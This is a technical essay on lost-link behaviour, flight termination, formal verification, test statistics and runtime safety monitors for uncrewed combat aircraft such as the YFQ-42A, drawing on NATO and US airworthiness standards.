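Clause 1412 requires every drone to have an emergency recovery capability. The designer can provide flight termination, a recovery procedure that reduces the danger to people on the ground, or both. NATO's examples of a recovery procedure are flying to a site where a crash should kill nobody, flying toward home to regain the link, and circling a set point. An ordinary lost-link profile could therefore satisfy the clause without a termination system.

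Whatever the designer chooses must work at every speed and altitude the aircraft can reach, and in the worst combination of environmental conditions. It must be protected against interference that could trigger it accidentally, and it must switch to a battery if the main electrical supply fails. Under clause 1413, a drone whose engine has stopped must remain controllable until it reaches a forced landing area. Its emergency power must last long enough for the crew to recognize the failure and for the drone to glide from maximum altitude to sea level. The allowance for recognition time matters because a crew may not understand the failure immediately, as when the pilot of the Predator B that crashed at Nogales saw it losing height without knowing why.

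A flight termination system that blows up the whole aircraft does not satisfy clause 1412. A system can still include smaller explosive devices, such as one that releases a parachute, if the crew has a master switch that isolates the devices' circuits. The restriction makes sense because an explosion scatters debris that could hurt the public, and a large charge would endanger ground staff before every flight.

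A country might still want a destructive charge to keep secret equipment from an enemy. NATO allows "special military modes", such as weapon release, that reduce safety below the code's normal level, as long as the aircraft keeps them securely separated from its basic systems when they are inactive. A charge for secrecy might also qualify, but the country would have to justify it separately from the emergency recovery capability.

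### What the American handbook adds

The American CCAs come under a different document, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), known as MIL-HDBK-516C. A public list of military standards shows no later full revision, though Dayton Aerospace's library has a change notice from November 2024. The handbook is guidance only, and a program can't cite it as a requirement. Its criteria take effect when the authority and the program adopt them in the aircraft's certification basis.

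According to the catalog summary in NPFC's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), the risk of losing an aircrew may not apply to uncrewed aircraft, but the risk to other people, equipment, property and the environment does. Under the handbook, assessors should also consider where the aircraft will fly, how long it is meant to last, and its "expendability".

That last word lets the Air Force accept weaker protection for a cheaper jet. This makes sense over an empty test range, but over a town, a cheap jet is as dangerous to the people below as an expensive one of the same size and speed.

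The Department of Defense described the criteria in the older revision B as "qualitative in nature". Under such criteria, two programs with very different lost-link timers could both comply if each persuaded its authority. Tailoring then determines much of what the rules require in practice. The Air Force's slides don't list the tailoring for CCAs, so outsiders can't infer the aircraft's lost-link requirements from the handbook alone.

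### A failure or an expected condition

In Edition 1, NATO treats total loss of the link as an emergency but requires every applicant to prepare for it, however reliable the link may be. The danger then depends on what the drone does next. NATO grades failures mainly by their effect on people:

- Catastrophic: uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone. This includes flight outside the planned or contingency areas.
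- Hazardous: a forced landing, or a controlled end to the flight, that may destroy the aircraft but should not kill anyone.
- Major: an emergency landing at a site chosen in advance, where nobody should be seriously injured.
- Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in the crew's workload.

A lost link may be only a minor failure if the contingency logic brings the jet home, but it can be catastrophic if the logic sends the jet outside its permitted area. The 2010 failure in which a Fire Scout strayed toward Washington could be classed as catastrophic even though nobody was hurt, because the class depends on what a failure could cause. Deliberately crashing an expensive jet in an empty desert is only hazardous under NATO's definitions but catastrophic on the U.S. Air Force's scale, which also counts the cost of the aircraft.

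The classification affects how carefully engineers must develop the software. DO-178B, the civil standard for airborne software that NATO cites, has levels from A, the strictest, to E. Under Edition 1, software needs level B if a single error in it could cause a catastrophic failure. If two independent and dissimilar parts would both have to fail to cause one, each part can meet level C, although the system as a whole stays at level B. A designer could apply this rule by pairing the contingency logic with a separately written check on the aircraft's position.

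The amount of evidence also depends on how often the link is likely to fail. NATO's target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a million flight hours. The highest failure rate the contingency logic can have is then

allowed failures per link loss = 1 in a million ÷ link losses per hour

The logic must fail no more than once in 10,000 link losses if the link fails once in 100 hours, or once in a million losses if an enemy jams it every hour. Engineers need roughly 3 ÷ p trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below p. That means about 30,000 trials in the first case and 3 million in the second. No program could fly that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and analysis.

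The code excludes deliberate interference, so it lets applicants use the lower, peacetime rate of link loss. That rate is reasonable for a drone patrolling a border, but a CCA will fly toward enemy jammers. The authority should therefore treat link loss as expected and judge a CCA's contingency logic as if it will be needed on every combat flight.

### A risk budget

A risk budget multiplies the chances of each step that leads to an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jet loses its link once in 100 flight hours, its contingency logic fails once in 1,000 losses, and an uncontrolled jet has one chance in 100 of hitting someone. The rate is

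1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

so the jet would hit someone once in 10 million flight hours. For comparison, EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets a civil target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, to match the risk from crewed aviation. If everyone the jet hits dies, lost links use up a tenth of that budget, and engine failures and other causes can use the rest.

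The same jet does much worse by other measures because some of them leave out the chance that a crash hits no one. The table assumes that every failure of the contingency logic leads to an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone.

| Measure | Rate for the invented jet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the ground, against EASA's target | 1 in 10 million hours | Ten times better than the target |
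| Catastrophic failures, against NATO's target | 1 in 100,000 hours | Ten times worse than the target |
| Loss of a jet worth more than $10 million, on the U.S. Air Force scale | 1 in 100,000 hours | High risk, for the top acquisition official to accept or refuse |

If a design can't meet NATO's target with current technology, NATO's fallback limit is one catastrophic failure per 100,000 hours, counting all causes together. Lost links alone would use up that limit, leaving no allowance for engine or flight-control failures.

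The chance of hitting someone depends mainly on where the jet comes down. It is roughly the population density multiplied by the area the crash affects. If that area is 1,000 square meters, the chance is about one in 100 in countryside with 10 people per square kilometer. In a town with 2,000 people per square kilometer, the same crash would hit two people on average if buildings sheltered nobody.

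If an enemy jams the link once an hour, the rate rises a hundredfold, to one person hit per 100,000 hours. Improving the logic until it fails only once in 100,000 link losses would cancel the increase. So would routing the jet over desert or sea with only one person per 10 square kilometers. Rerouting is probably much easier, but the detour uses fuel, which shortens the time the jet can hold while it tries to regain its link.

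The multiplication also assumes that jamming the link doesn't make the contingency logic more likely to fail. An enemy who jams the link and falsifies the jet's position at the same time breaks that assumption. If the attack makes the logic fail in one link loss out of ten, the rate rises another hundredfold. The authority should ask for a separate failure rate under combined attack, because a peacetime average is little help in estimating it.

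### Commanded and automatic termination

Flight termination can change a catastrophic failure into a hazardous one by bringing the jet down where nobody is likely to be. In commanded termination, a range safety officer tracks the aircraft and sends a radio signal if it is about to cross a boundary. An onboard receiver then stops the engine, forces the controls into a position that brings the aircraft down, or uses another approved method.

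*Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes how early systems also handled a lost signal. The ground station transmitted a continuous tone, and the system could end the flight if the tone disappeared for longer than a set time, which varied between ranges and types of equipment. Ending the flight protects the public from an aircraft that nobody can command, but a blocked antenna or a fault on the ground can also trigger it and destroy a healthy aircraft.

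Commanded systems also need a clear path for the radio signal. Agte and colleagues put the usual radio horizon for ground stations at 40 to 60 kilometers. Over flat ground, a jet at 10,000 meters could be in range from about 400 kilometers away, but at 300 meters the limit falls to about 70. Satellites and relay aircraft extend the range, but they add delay, expense or equipment that can fail.

An automatic system on board decides whether to end the flight. Before the flight, planners load the permitted area and other mission limits, with a digital signature to guard against tampering. During the flight, the system estimates its position from satellite and inertial measurements and ends the flight if the aircraft breaks a limit. Agte and colleagues describe designs with several satellite receivers, two processors, an altimeter and separate firing circuits. NASA first flew a test unit on a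 small rocket at White Sands in April 2006, and such systems are now standard on American space launches.

An automatic termination system on the aircraft doesn't need a radio signal from the ground, but it makes the flight depend on the software and its position estimate. Several identical satellite receivers protect against one of them breaking, but not against a false signal that all of them accept. If the termination system takes its position from the same navigation software as the contingency logic, one error can cause both to fail.

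### Reliability and redundancy

According to Agte and colleagues, American ranges require the components of a termination system to have a reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. In practice, engineers certify the components first, then the assembled module, and finally the complete vehicle.

Redundancy makes the required reliability easier to reach. Suppose a system has two independent receivers, either of which can end the flight, and each fails 3 times in 100. Both will fail 9 times in 10,000, so the pair has a reliability of 0.9991. If they share a battery that fails once in 500 uses, the reliability falls to about 0.997, and adding more receivers to the same battery can't raise it above 0.998.

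A fault in either receiver could also end the flight by mistake. Designers could use three receivers and require two to agree, so that a single false signal would not end the flight. But for the system to reach a reliability of 0.999, each receiver could then fail to respond no more than about 1.8 times in 100.

### Test-range rules

The Range Commanders Council, which represents American military test ranges, publishes common safety standards. Its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) predates the CCA program. *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers the risk a test may create. The newest of the three is the *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (June 2025).

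Individual ranges adapt these standards. The *Flight Termination System* page of Vandenberg Space Force Base, a launch site in California, has documents dated 9 June that include a checklist for compliance with the 2025 standard and examples of how to change a requirement, add one, or show that one doesn't apply. Two ranges could therefore require different equipment on the same aircraft.

### Where to draw the boundary

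An aircraft keeps moving after its flight has been ended, so a termination line has to lie well inside the area it protects. If the jet falls without lift or air resistance, it travels forward by

distance = v × (t + √(2h ÷ g))

where v is its speed, t the time between crossing the line and losing power and lift, h its height, and g the acceleration of gravity. At 250 meters per second and 10,000 meters, with a three-second delay, that is about 12 kilometers. Air resistance would shorten the distance, while a tailwind could lengthen it.

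If the termination system only stops the engine, the jet could travel much farther. A jet that glides 10 meters forward for every meter it descends could cover 100 kilometers from the same height. The system therefore has to prevent a glide as well as remove the thrust.

The line also needs a margin for navigation error. In the earlier example of a jet without satellite navigation, the 95 percent error after 40 minutes was 2.6 kilometers. Adding that to the 12 kilometers puts the line almost 15 kilometers inside the boundary. That may leave little room to fly in a narrow test area, so the range might require a lower altitude, a slower speed or a better source of position.

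### From the test range to combat

On a test flight, the case for termination is strong because the software is new, the surrounding towns are in friendly territory, and the range has set aside an empty area for the wreckage. Losing an aircraft is expensive, but people outside the range never agreed to share the risk of testing it.

In combat, flight termination equipment gives the enemy a way to destroy aircraft without firing at them. If a CCA ended its flight whenever its link failed, an enemy could destroy it by jamming the link. If it ended its flight on leaving a permitted area, an enemy could try to falsify its satellite navigation so that it appeared to have left. Encryption protects against forged termination commands, but it can't protect a system that ends the flight when it loses the signal.

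False alarms also matter more in a large fleet. If a termination system ends a flight by mistake once in 100,000 hours, 500 CCAs flying 200 hours each a year will lose one jet a year on average, not counting any errors an enemy causes.

One solution is to carry the equipment only during tests. American engineers build telemetry and termination units for test firings of the AGM-88 HARM, an anti-radar missile, and a CCA program could do the same. But removing the equipment would change the configuration that the airworthiness authority assessed, so the program would need to show that the aircraft was safe enough without it.

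A test range can require an American CCA prototype to have a termination system for a test there, whatever the Air Force decides for the production aircraft. Agte and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that automatic termination had not yet spread from NASA and the Space Force to the other services, so the CCA prototypes flying at the time probably didn't depend on it.

A production jet also has to fly over friendly towns on its way to and from a war. Planners could arm the flight termination system there and disable it over enemy territory. But if the system armed whenever the jet's satellite position showed friendly ground, an enemy could arm it with a false signal. Requiring the jet's inertial position, uncorrected by satellite signals, to agree would make that harder. Because the inertial error grows during the flight, the system would have to arm later on the way home than planners might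 like.

Over enemy territory, the need to protect secrets complicates the decision to end a flight. Ending it may drop radios, sensors and encryption equipment where the enemy can collect them, as the wreckage of Russia's Okhotnik showed. Letting the jet fly on may be worse if it lands in one piece, as the American RQ-170 apparently did in Iran. A jet that can still steer could erase its encryption keys and mission software and head for deep water or friendly ground before its fuel runs out. Otherwise, a termination system may have little influence over where the wreckage lands, and erasing the data may be the only useful thing left to do.

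## Specifying and testing the contingency logic

NATO's code requires an authority to approve each drone's link-loss strategy, but engineers can't test a strategy that consists only of "return if the link is lost". It doesn't specify which link, how long it has to be down, where the jet should go, how soon it must get there, or what happens if the link comes back on the way. Engineers usually start filling these gaps with a hazard analysis, in which they list the accidents they want to prevent, then work backward to what each part of the system must do.

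### Hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

The closest public example to a CCA is an analysis of Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). A neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and separate safety software would correct any command that risked a collision or took the wingman out of its permitted airspace. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard who could take over at any time.

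Their method maps the commands and feedback passing between the aircraft, their software and the people involved. For each signal, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, fail to send it, send it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too briefly. This can reveal accidents in which no part breaks, such as when one program sends a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots.

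The same questions apply to the command "start the lost-link profile". The Reaper at Kanoya started its lost-link climb in the wrong situation, after it had touched down. The Reaper that flew toward Tajikistan in 2009 may never have started its profile. The Predator that crashed in 2016 stopped following its emergency route too soon, because its uplink had come back without its downlink. A CCA that waits four minutes before reacting will start its profile too late if a missile battery is 50 kilometers ahead.

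Hobbs and colleagues wrote requirements for cases where the lead's data could be wrong, late or missing. The table lists the main ones.

| Problem | What the wingman must do |
|---|---|
| The lead's position report is implausible | Report why it is invalid, notify the lead or the ground station, and follow a contingency plan |
| The position report is missing | Warn the lead's pilot and the operator that it doesn't know where the lead is, and follow a contingency plan |
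| The position report is slightly late | Tolerate the delay |
| The ordered formation position is missing | Report that it has no position to fly to, and follow a contingency plan |
| The ordered formation position is unsafe | Not go there |

A plausibility check can be simple. If a jet flying at 250 meters per second seems to have moved two kilometers in the past second, the position report is wrong. Missing data is harder, because the wingman has to estimate where the lead has gone. If the lead accelerates sideways at 30 meters per second squared, about three times gravity, it will be 375 meters from its predicted position after five seconds. A wingman 500 meters away can rule out a collision for less than six seconds. A jet that loses all contact with its lead therefore needs two timers, one of a few seconds for moving clear and a much longer one for declaring lost link.

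The table repeatedly calls for "a contingency plan" without specifying one. Hobbs and colleagues give examples, including holding the current path, returning to base, loitering and flying to a distant point, but don't choose between them. They say that writing a plan for each case is "a non-trivial task in itself" and will generate more requirements. The right plan depends on the surroundings. Holding the current path is dangerous if the lead is turning toward the wingman, and turning away is dangerous if another drone is on that side.

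Have Leash also had a safety pilot to fall back on, which a CCA does not. The pilot would take control if the safety software failed, and would check the instruments against the view outside. The analysis assumed daylight, good weather and no enemy interference. Its questions are a good list for CCA designers, but they will need new answers wherever the analysis relied on the pilot.

### Writing a requirement that has one meaning

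A hazard analysis produces requirements in ordinary English, which can be ambiguous even when written carefully. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project built around ICAROUS, software that lets drones fly without constant supervision. At one point the paper describes a setting that keeps the drone 250 feet from other aircraft horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically, but the formal requirement uses *or*. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 300 feet apart would satisfy the formal requirement but not the English description.

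To prevent such confusion, NASA engineers write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with six fields: the phase when the rule applies, the condition that triggers it, the component it governs, the word "shall", the timing, and the required result. A lost-link rule in that style might read, "In flight, when the link has been silent for T seconds, the aircraft shall within D minutes satisfy landed or terminated."

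To test that rule, engineers need a model of what the aircraft can do. The table describes a small state machine, which lists the conditions the jet can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

| State | What the jet does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | Carries out its orders | Heartbeats stop: waiting, and the link timer starts |
| Waiting | Continues with its last order | A heartbeat arrives: linked, and the timer returns to zero. The timer reaches T: holding |
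| Holding | Circles a set point and tries to reconnect | A supervisor confirms an order: linked. Holding time ends, or fuel falls to the amount needed to get home: returning |
| Returning | Flies the set route home | A supervisor confirms an order: linked. The jet touches down: landed. No runway is in reach: terminated |
| Landed | Stays on the ground | Nothing |
| Terminated | Has ended its flight in an approved area | Nothing |

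The table exposes a gap in the rule. If a supervisor regains control and sends the jet back to work, it shouldn't have to land by the old deadline. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the corrected rule is

□ (silence ≥ T → ◇≤D (landed ∨ terminated ∨ resumed))

The square means "at every moment", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next D minutes". "Resumed" means a supervisor has confirmed a new order.

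The formula's deadline, D, can also be harder to meet when the jet is closer to base, because the fuel rule lets it hold for longer. The invented jet in the earlier fuel example lost its link 600 kilometers from base with 1,500 kilograms of fuel. In still air it could hold for 50 minutes and fly home in 40. If the approach and landing take 10 minutes, D could be 100 minutes. But if the same jet loses its link 150 kilometers from base, the trip home takes only 10 minutes and 200 kilograms of fuel. The fuel rule then lets it hold for 110 minutes, so it lands after 130, 30 minutes past the deadline. Limiting the hold to 50 minutes solves this for that fuel load.

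### How the jet can obey the rule and still run out of fuel

The rule has a more serious flaw. Suppose T is 30 seconds and an enemy uses the on-off jamming described earlier, which allows the link to return for one second in every 30. The table shows the jet on patrol 600 kilometers from base, burning 20 kilograms of fuel a minute.

| Time | State | Link timer | Fuel aboard | Fuel needed to get home and land |
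|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linked | 0 | 1,500 kg | 1,000 kg |
| 29 seconds | Waiting | 29 seconds | 1,490 kg | 1,000 kg |
| 30 seconds | Linked | 0 | 1,490 kg | 1,000 kg |
| 25 minutes | Linked | 0 | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |
| 50 minutes | Linked | 0 | 500 kg | 1,000 kg |
| 75 minutes | Linked | 0 | 0 | 1,000 kg |

Suppose a rule requires the jet to act once its command link has been silent for 30 seconds. If the link drops and returns 150 times, each time within 30 seconds, the jet can run out of fuel without ever breaking the rule. Logicians call the rule vacuously true in this case because its condition was never met.

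Changing the threshold only changes the interval at which the link has to come back. A better solution is a separate fuel rule that doesn't mention the link:

□ (landed ∨ terminated ∨ fuel aboard ≥ fuel needed to reach a runway and land)

The jet in the table breaks this rule just after 25 minutes. To satisfy it, engineers would let the jet go straight from the linked or waiting state to the returning state when its fuel falls to the amount needed to return. If planners want a supervisor to be able to use up that fuel in an emergency, the rule needs an exception for a confirmed override, and a heartbeat alone shouldn't count as one.

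### Checking every possible path

Model checking finds the one-second gap by exhaustive search, though a person might also find it by thinking like a jammer. A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state and follows every event that could happen next, then every event after that, until it finds no new states. If any path breaks a rule, the program prints that path as a counterexample, much like the table above. Here the supervisor might manage to send "return" during one of the gaps, but the program also explores the path on which nobody does.

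The linked and waiting states are small enough to search completely. If engineers measure time in seconds and fuel in seconds of cruising, there are 2 states, 31 timer readings, 4,501 fuel levels and 2 link conditions (up or down). That makes at most about 560,000 combinations, which a laptop can check in seconds. Four such jets together have about 10²³ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Engineers therefore use coarser steps, analyze each jet separately, or use mathematical methods that check many combinations at once.

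A model checker tests only the rules that engineers give it. If the landing deadline were the only rule, it would report no violation even if the simulated jet ran out of fuel. It also checks a model of the software rather than the software itself. Dutle and colleagues warn that a property that holds in the model may fail in the real system if the model is inaccurate or another fault makes the system behave unpredictably. In 2020 they considered it impractical to formally verify all of ICAROUS, and expected machine-learning components to be especially difficult.

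Their project therefore also checks the rules during flight. Engineers write a requirement in FRETISH, and a program called FRET turns it into temporal logic. A prototype translator, Ogma, passes the result to a program called Copilot, which produces C code to run on the aircraft. That code uses predictable amounts of memory and time, so it shouldn't delay other software unexpectedly. If the aircraft breaks a requirement, the code alerts the operator.

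The work was still in progress in 2020, and two limitations matter for a CCA. New requirements meant generating new monitors and installing them before the flight. On a military jet, that could count as a software change and require an airworthiness assessment, so it would be easier to certify a monitor once and change only its numbers. Dutle and colleagues suggest something similar. The monitors also detected violations without correcting them, and an alert is of little use when the operator can't receive it.

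Some rules also suit a flight monitor better than others. A monitor can detect a missed 100-minute deadline only after the 100 minutes are over, but every second it can compare the fuel aboard with the fuel needed, while the jet can still get home.

### What software levels check

The software levels that NATO cites determine how thoroughly engineers must show that the code meets its requirements. DO-178C, the current edition of the civil standard, has 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The levels differ partly in how much of the code's structure the tests must exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both the true and false outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

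Suppose a jet should leave its patrol if the link timer has expired and no radio silence is planned, or if its fuel has fallen to the amount needed to get home. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A.

| Timer expired | Radio silence planned | Fuel down to the amount needed | Should the jet leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
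| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough structural coverage for level B. But they would give the same results if the fuel condition never worked. Engineers should still find that fault at level B, because they also have to test each requirement, including the one about fuel. If nobody wrote a fuel requirement, the code could pass at level A and still let the jet run out of fuel when a jammer switches on and off.

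These coverage measures reveal much less about a neural network, because its code performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. A few tests can execute all of that code and still leave almost all of the network's behavior untested, which is a good reason to keep learned components out of the contingency logic. The software levels for the FQ-42 and FQ-44 are not public.

### From a simulator to a real aircraft

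Simulation is the cheapest way to run the whole system. Engineers can cut a simulated link thousands of times, in different winds and at different points in the flight. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect the aircraft's real computers and radios to a simulator that supplies artificial sensor readings. They can then weaken the radio signal in the cable until the link fails. Such a test can reveal faults that a simulation on an office computer would miss, such as a flight computer that takes too long to respond.

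Flight tests can mix real and simulated aircraft too. In the Have Leash plan, the lead could be a real jet, a simulator with a pilot on the ground, or a computer program that sends the wingman false position reports. The wingman could fly at full speed toward a simulated aircraft before anyone risked a real one. Hobbs and colleagues also planned to test the safety software with a scripted controller in place of the neural network, so that engineers could send a dangerous command on purpose and see whether the software corrected it.

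For a lost-link test, engineers can switch off the transmitter, or leave it on and have the jet ignore its messages. The second method is safer because they can restore the link quickly, but it doesn't test how the radio behaves when the signal disappears. Either way, range staff will probably want a separate radio for stopping the test, and nothing sent over that radio should reset the link timer.

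Link-loss tests are most useful under difficult conditions. Cutting the link once in level flight, with plenty of fuel and no faults on the jet, tests the easiest case. Engineers could also cut it during the landing roll, as happened at Kanoya, or halfway through an update to the lost-link profile. They could cut only the downlink, or restore the link for one second in every 30.

A planned test can also show less when the aircraft makes more decisions for itself. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, studied a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing spots by scanning the ground with a laser for a clear area 10 meters across, with a further 10 meters free of obstacles. The helicopter completed its mission under controlled conditions, but its software lacked the judgment a pilot would use in conditions the programmers hadn't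 anticipated.

Costello and colleagues contrast this with the Navy's Fire Scout, which flies to a planned point after losing its link and lands without evaluating the site. Testers can easily check whether the Fire Scout reached the right point. A CCA that looks for craters before landing would be safer over a damaged base, but testers would have to judge how well it assesses runways that were not used in its development.

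The nearest public lost-link test of a CCA-like jet involved Kratos's uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie. Defence Industry Europe's *Kratos* reports that, in a simulated loss of communications at the end of one flight, the aircraft navigated to its landing site and came down within the target zone. This shows that the basic sequence can work, but the published account doesn't describe any jamming or false navigation signals, and "simulated" may mean that the operators could have retaken control.

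If similar tests have been run on the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, their results are not public. The main public accounts concern other abilities. The YFQ-44A's missile test in July depended on the jet receiving orders. Cranny-Evans (2026) reports in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* that the jet switched in flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's. Cutting the link during such a switch would be a good test of whether the contingency logic is separate from both programs.

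The manufacturers lead the development tests, and the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base carries out independent evaluations, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*.

### How many tests are enough

The earlier risk budget assumed that the contingency logic fails once in 1,000 link losses. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ p, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show that the rate is below that. The rule comes from asking how likely a run of successes would be if the claim were false. If the logic fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

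n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 percent confidence that lost-link logic fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes 2,995 independent tests without a failure. By the same calculation, the Valkyrie's single success shows with 95 percent confidence only that its logic fails less than 95 percent of the time.

If one trial fails, engineers need about 4,740 trials in all to support the same claim. In practice they would probably fix the fault, and the earlier successes would then be evidence about the old version of the software. Some of that evidence may still apply if the change is small and well isolated from the rest of the software, but otherwise engineers have to restart the count.

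The test is also hard to pass. Logic that fails once in 3,000 link losses has a third of the allowed failure rate, but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. Logic would need to fail no more than about once in 58,000 link losses to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

If each trial lasted the full 100 minutes of the earlier example, 3,000 trials would take 5,000 flight hours. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time could finish them in five hours. But the simulated trials may not all count as independent evidence, because they use the same models of the aircraft, the weather and the radio. If the radio model omits the way a wing blocks the antenna, every trial will have the same error.

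Runs can also resemble one another. Suppose engineers create 30 scenarios and run each 100 times with slightly different winds. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics gives

effective trials = 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

With no failures, 275 independent trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 92, not below 1 in 1,000. Adding scenarios would help much more than repeating the existing ones.

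More runs can't remove doubt about the simulator. If engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that it omits some wartime condition in which the logic always fails, they can't reasonably put the chance of failure in that condition below 1 percent. They would have to test the simulator against real flights, particularly flights they hadn't used to build it. Random trials have a similar problem, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the logic fails most often.

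Companies developing mission software face the same limits. Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa trained AI pilots in simulation and then had them fly L-29 jets, with people aboard, against virtual opponents. Gabe Beard, who manages tactical AI programs at Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, told Aerospace Testing International in December 2025 that the transfer from simulation to real flight had improved between two tests. He also said the company would never be able to verify every possible use, such as an attack on a missile battery, in live tests. Contingency logic is much simpler than an AI pilot, so engineers can check more of it by analysis and save their flight hours for testing the aircraft, the radios and the simulator's assumptions.

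Hobbs and colleagues suggest that verifying an autonomous control system by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of test hours. That figure is a poor guide for a CCA because it comes from a study of self-driving cars that counted miles instead of hours and used human drivers' very low death rate as the benchmark.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash and found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the change. Test flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

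The YFQ-42A crash stemmed from a fault in a new, high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had developed for the CCA prototype, as company president David Alexander explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). Neither the company nor the Air Force described the crash as a lost-link accident. The autopilot belongs to the basic flying software, not the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), so separating the two didn't prevent the crash.

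Contingency logic also depends on the basic flying software. Even if it picks the right moment to leave and the right route home, the autopilot still has to fly that route. An independent check on the contingency logic won't help if the autopilot is faulty and the check's corrections also go through it.

Weight and center of gravity matter throughout the flight. An aircraft that is 10 percent heavier than its software assumes stalls at a speed about 5 percent higher, so an approach speed based on the assumed weight may leave too little margin. The center of gravity affects how strongly the aircraft responds when the autopilot moves its control surfaces. Both change as a CCA burns fuel, and they change suddenly when it launches a missile of about 160 kilograms. General Atomics' release doesn't give the size or direction of the autopilot's error, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to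 causing trouble on earlier flights.

Engineers need to test how the jet responds to a lost link with different weapon loads. A jet that can carry two missiles may have both, only the left, only the right, or neither. Those four loads, three fuel levels, five kinds of link failure and six phases of flight make 360 combinations. If engineers spread 3,000 trials evenly among them, each combination gets about eight.

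According to Breaking Defense, Colonel Helfrich of the Air Force told reporters that the response to the crash supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". That is a reasonable argument for the autopilot fault, which destroyed one jet over a desert and might otherwise have destroyed several in service. But a fault in the contingency logic appears only after something else has failed, unlike an autopilot fault, which can appear on any flight. If testers seldom cut the link, most of the risk from faults in the contingency logic will remain when the jet goes to war.

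## Monitors that limit the mission software in flight

Mission software is harder to check before a flight than contingency logic, but runtime assurance is a way to fly it. A small verified program, the monitor, checks each of its commands before the aircraft carries it out. If a command would take the aircraft past a limit, a verified backup replaces or corrects it. The Have Leash analysis of a neural-network wingman assumed safety software of this kind.

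The check doesn't depend on how the mission software chose its command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever the unverified software changes. That would suit the Air Force's plan to keep replacing the mission software on its CCAs while leaving the flight-critical software alone. There is no public information on which monitors the FQ-42 and FQ-44 carry.

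### One cycle of a monitor

Suppose a CCA is following a target toward a border it must not cross. Ten times a second, a monitor could go through these steps:

1. The mission software proposes a command, such as "continue straight ahead".
2. The monitor calculates where the jet would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup, which is a hard turn away from the border followed by a flight to a holding circle.
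4. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in the circle, the jet carries out the proposed command. If not, the backup takes over.

The monitor passes a command only if the jet will still have a checked escape route afterward. When a command fails, the jet takes the escape route from the previous cycle. The route planner therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified planner proposes the escape route and the monitor checks it. If the planner can't find a new route, the aircraft follows the last one that passed.

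The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft that is still within its limits may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

Engineers can also calculate the safe combinations of position, speed and heading before the flight and store them, so the monitor only has to look them up. For a complicated aircraft, that calculation may be impractical, or it may produce a safe region much smaller than the real one. Simulating the escape route in flight works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

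### How close to the border the jet can fly

The monitor in this example has to know how much room a turn takes. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² ÷ (g × √(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the jet's weight. In a 3 g turn, n is 3. Part of the lift holds the jet up, which leaves a sideways acceleration of about 2.83 g to turn it. At 250 meters per second, the radius is about 2.25 kilometers.

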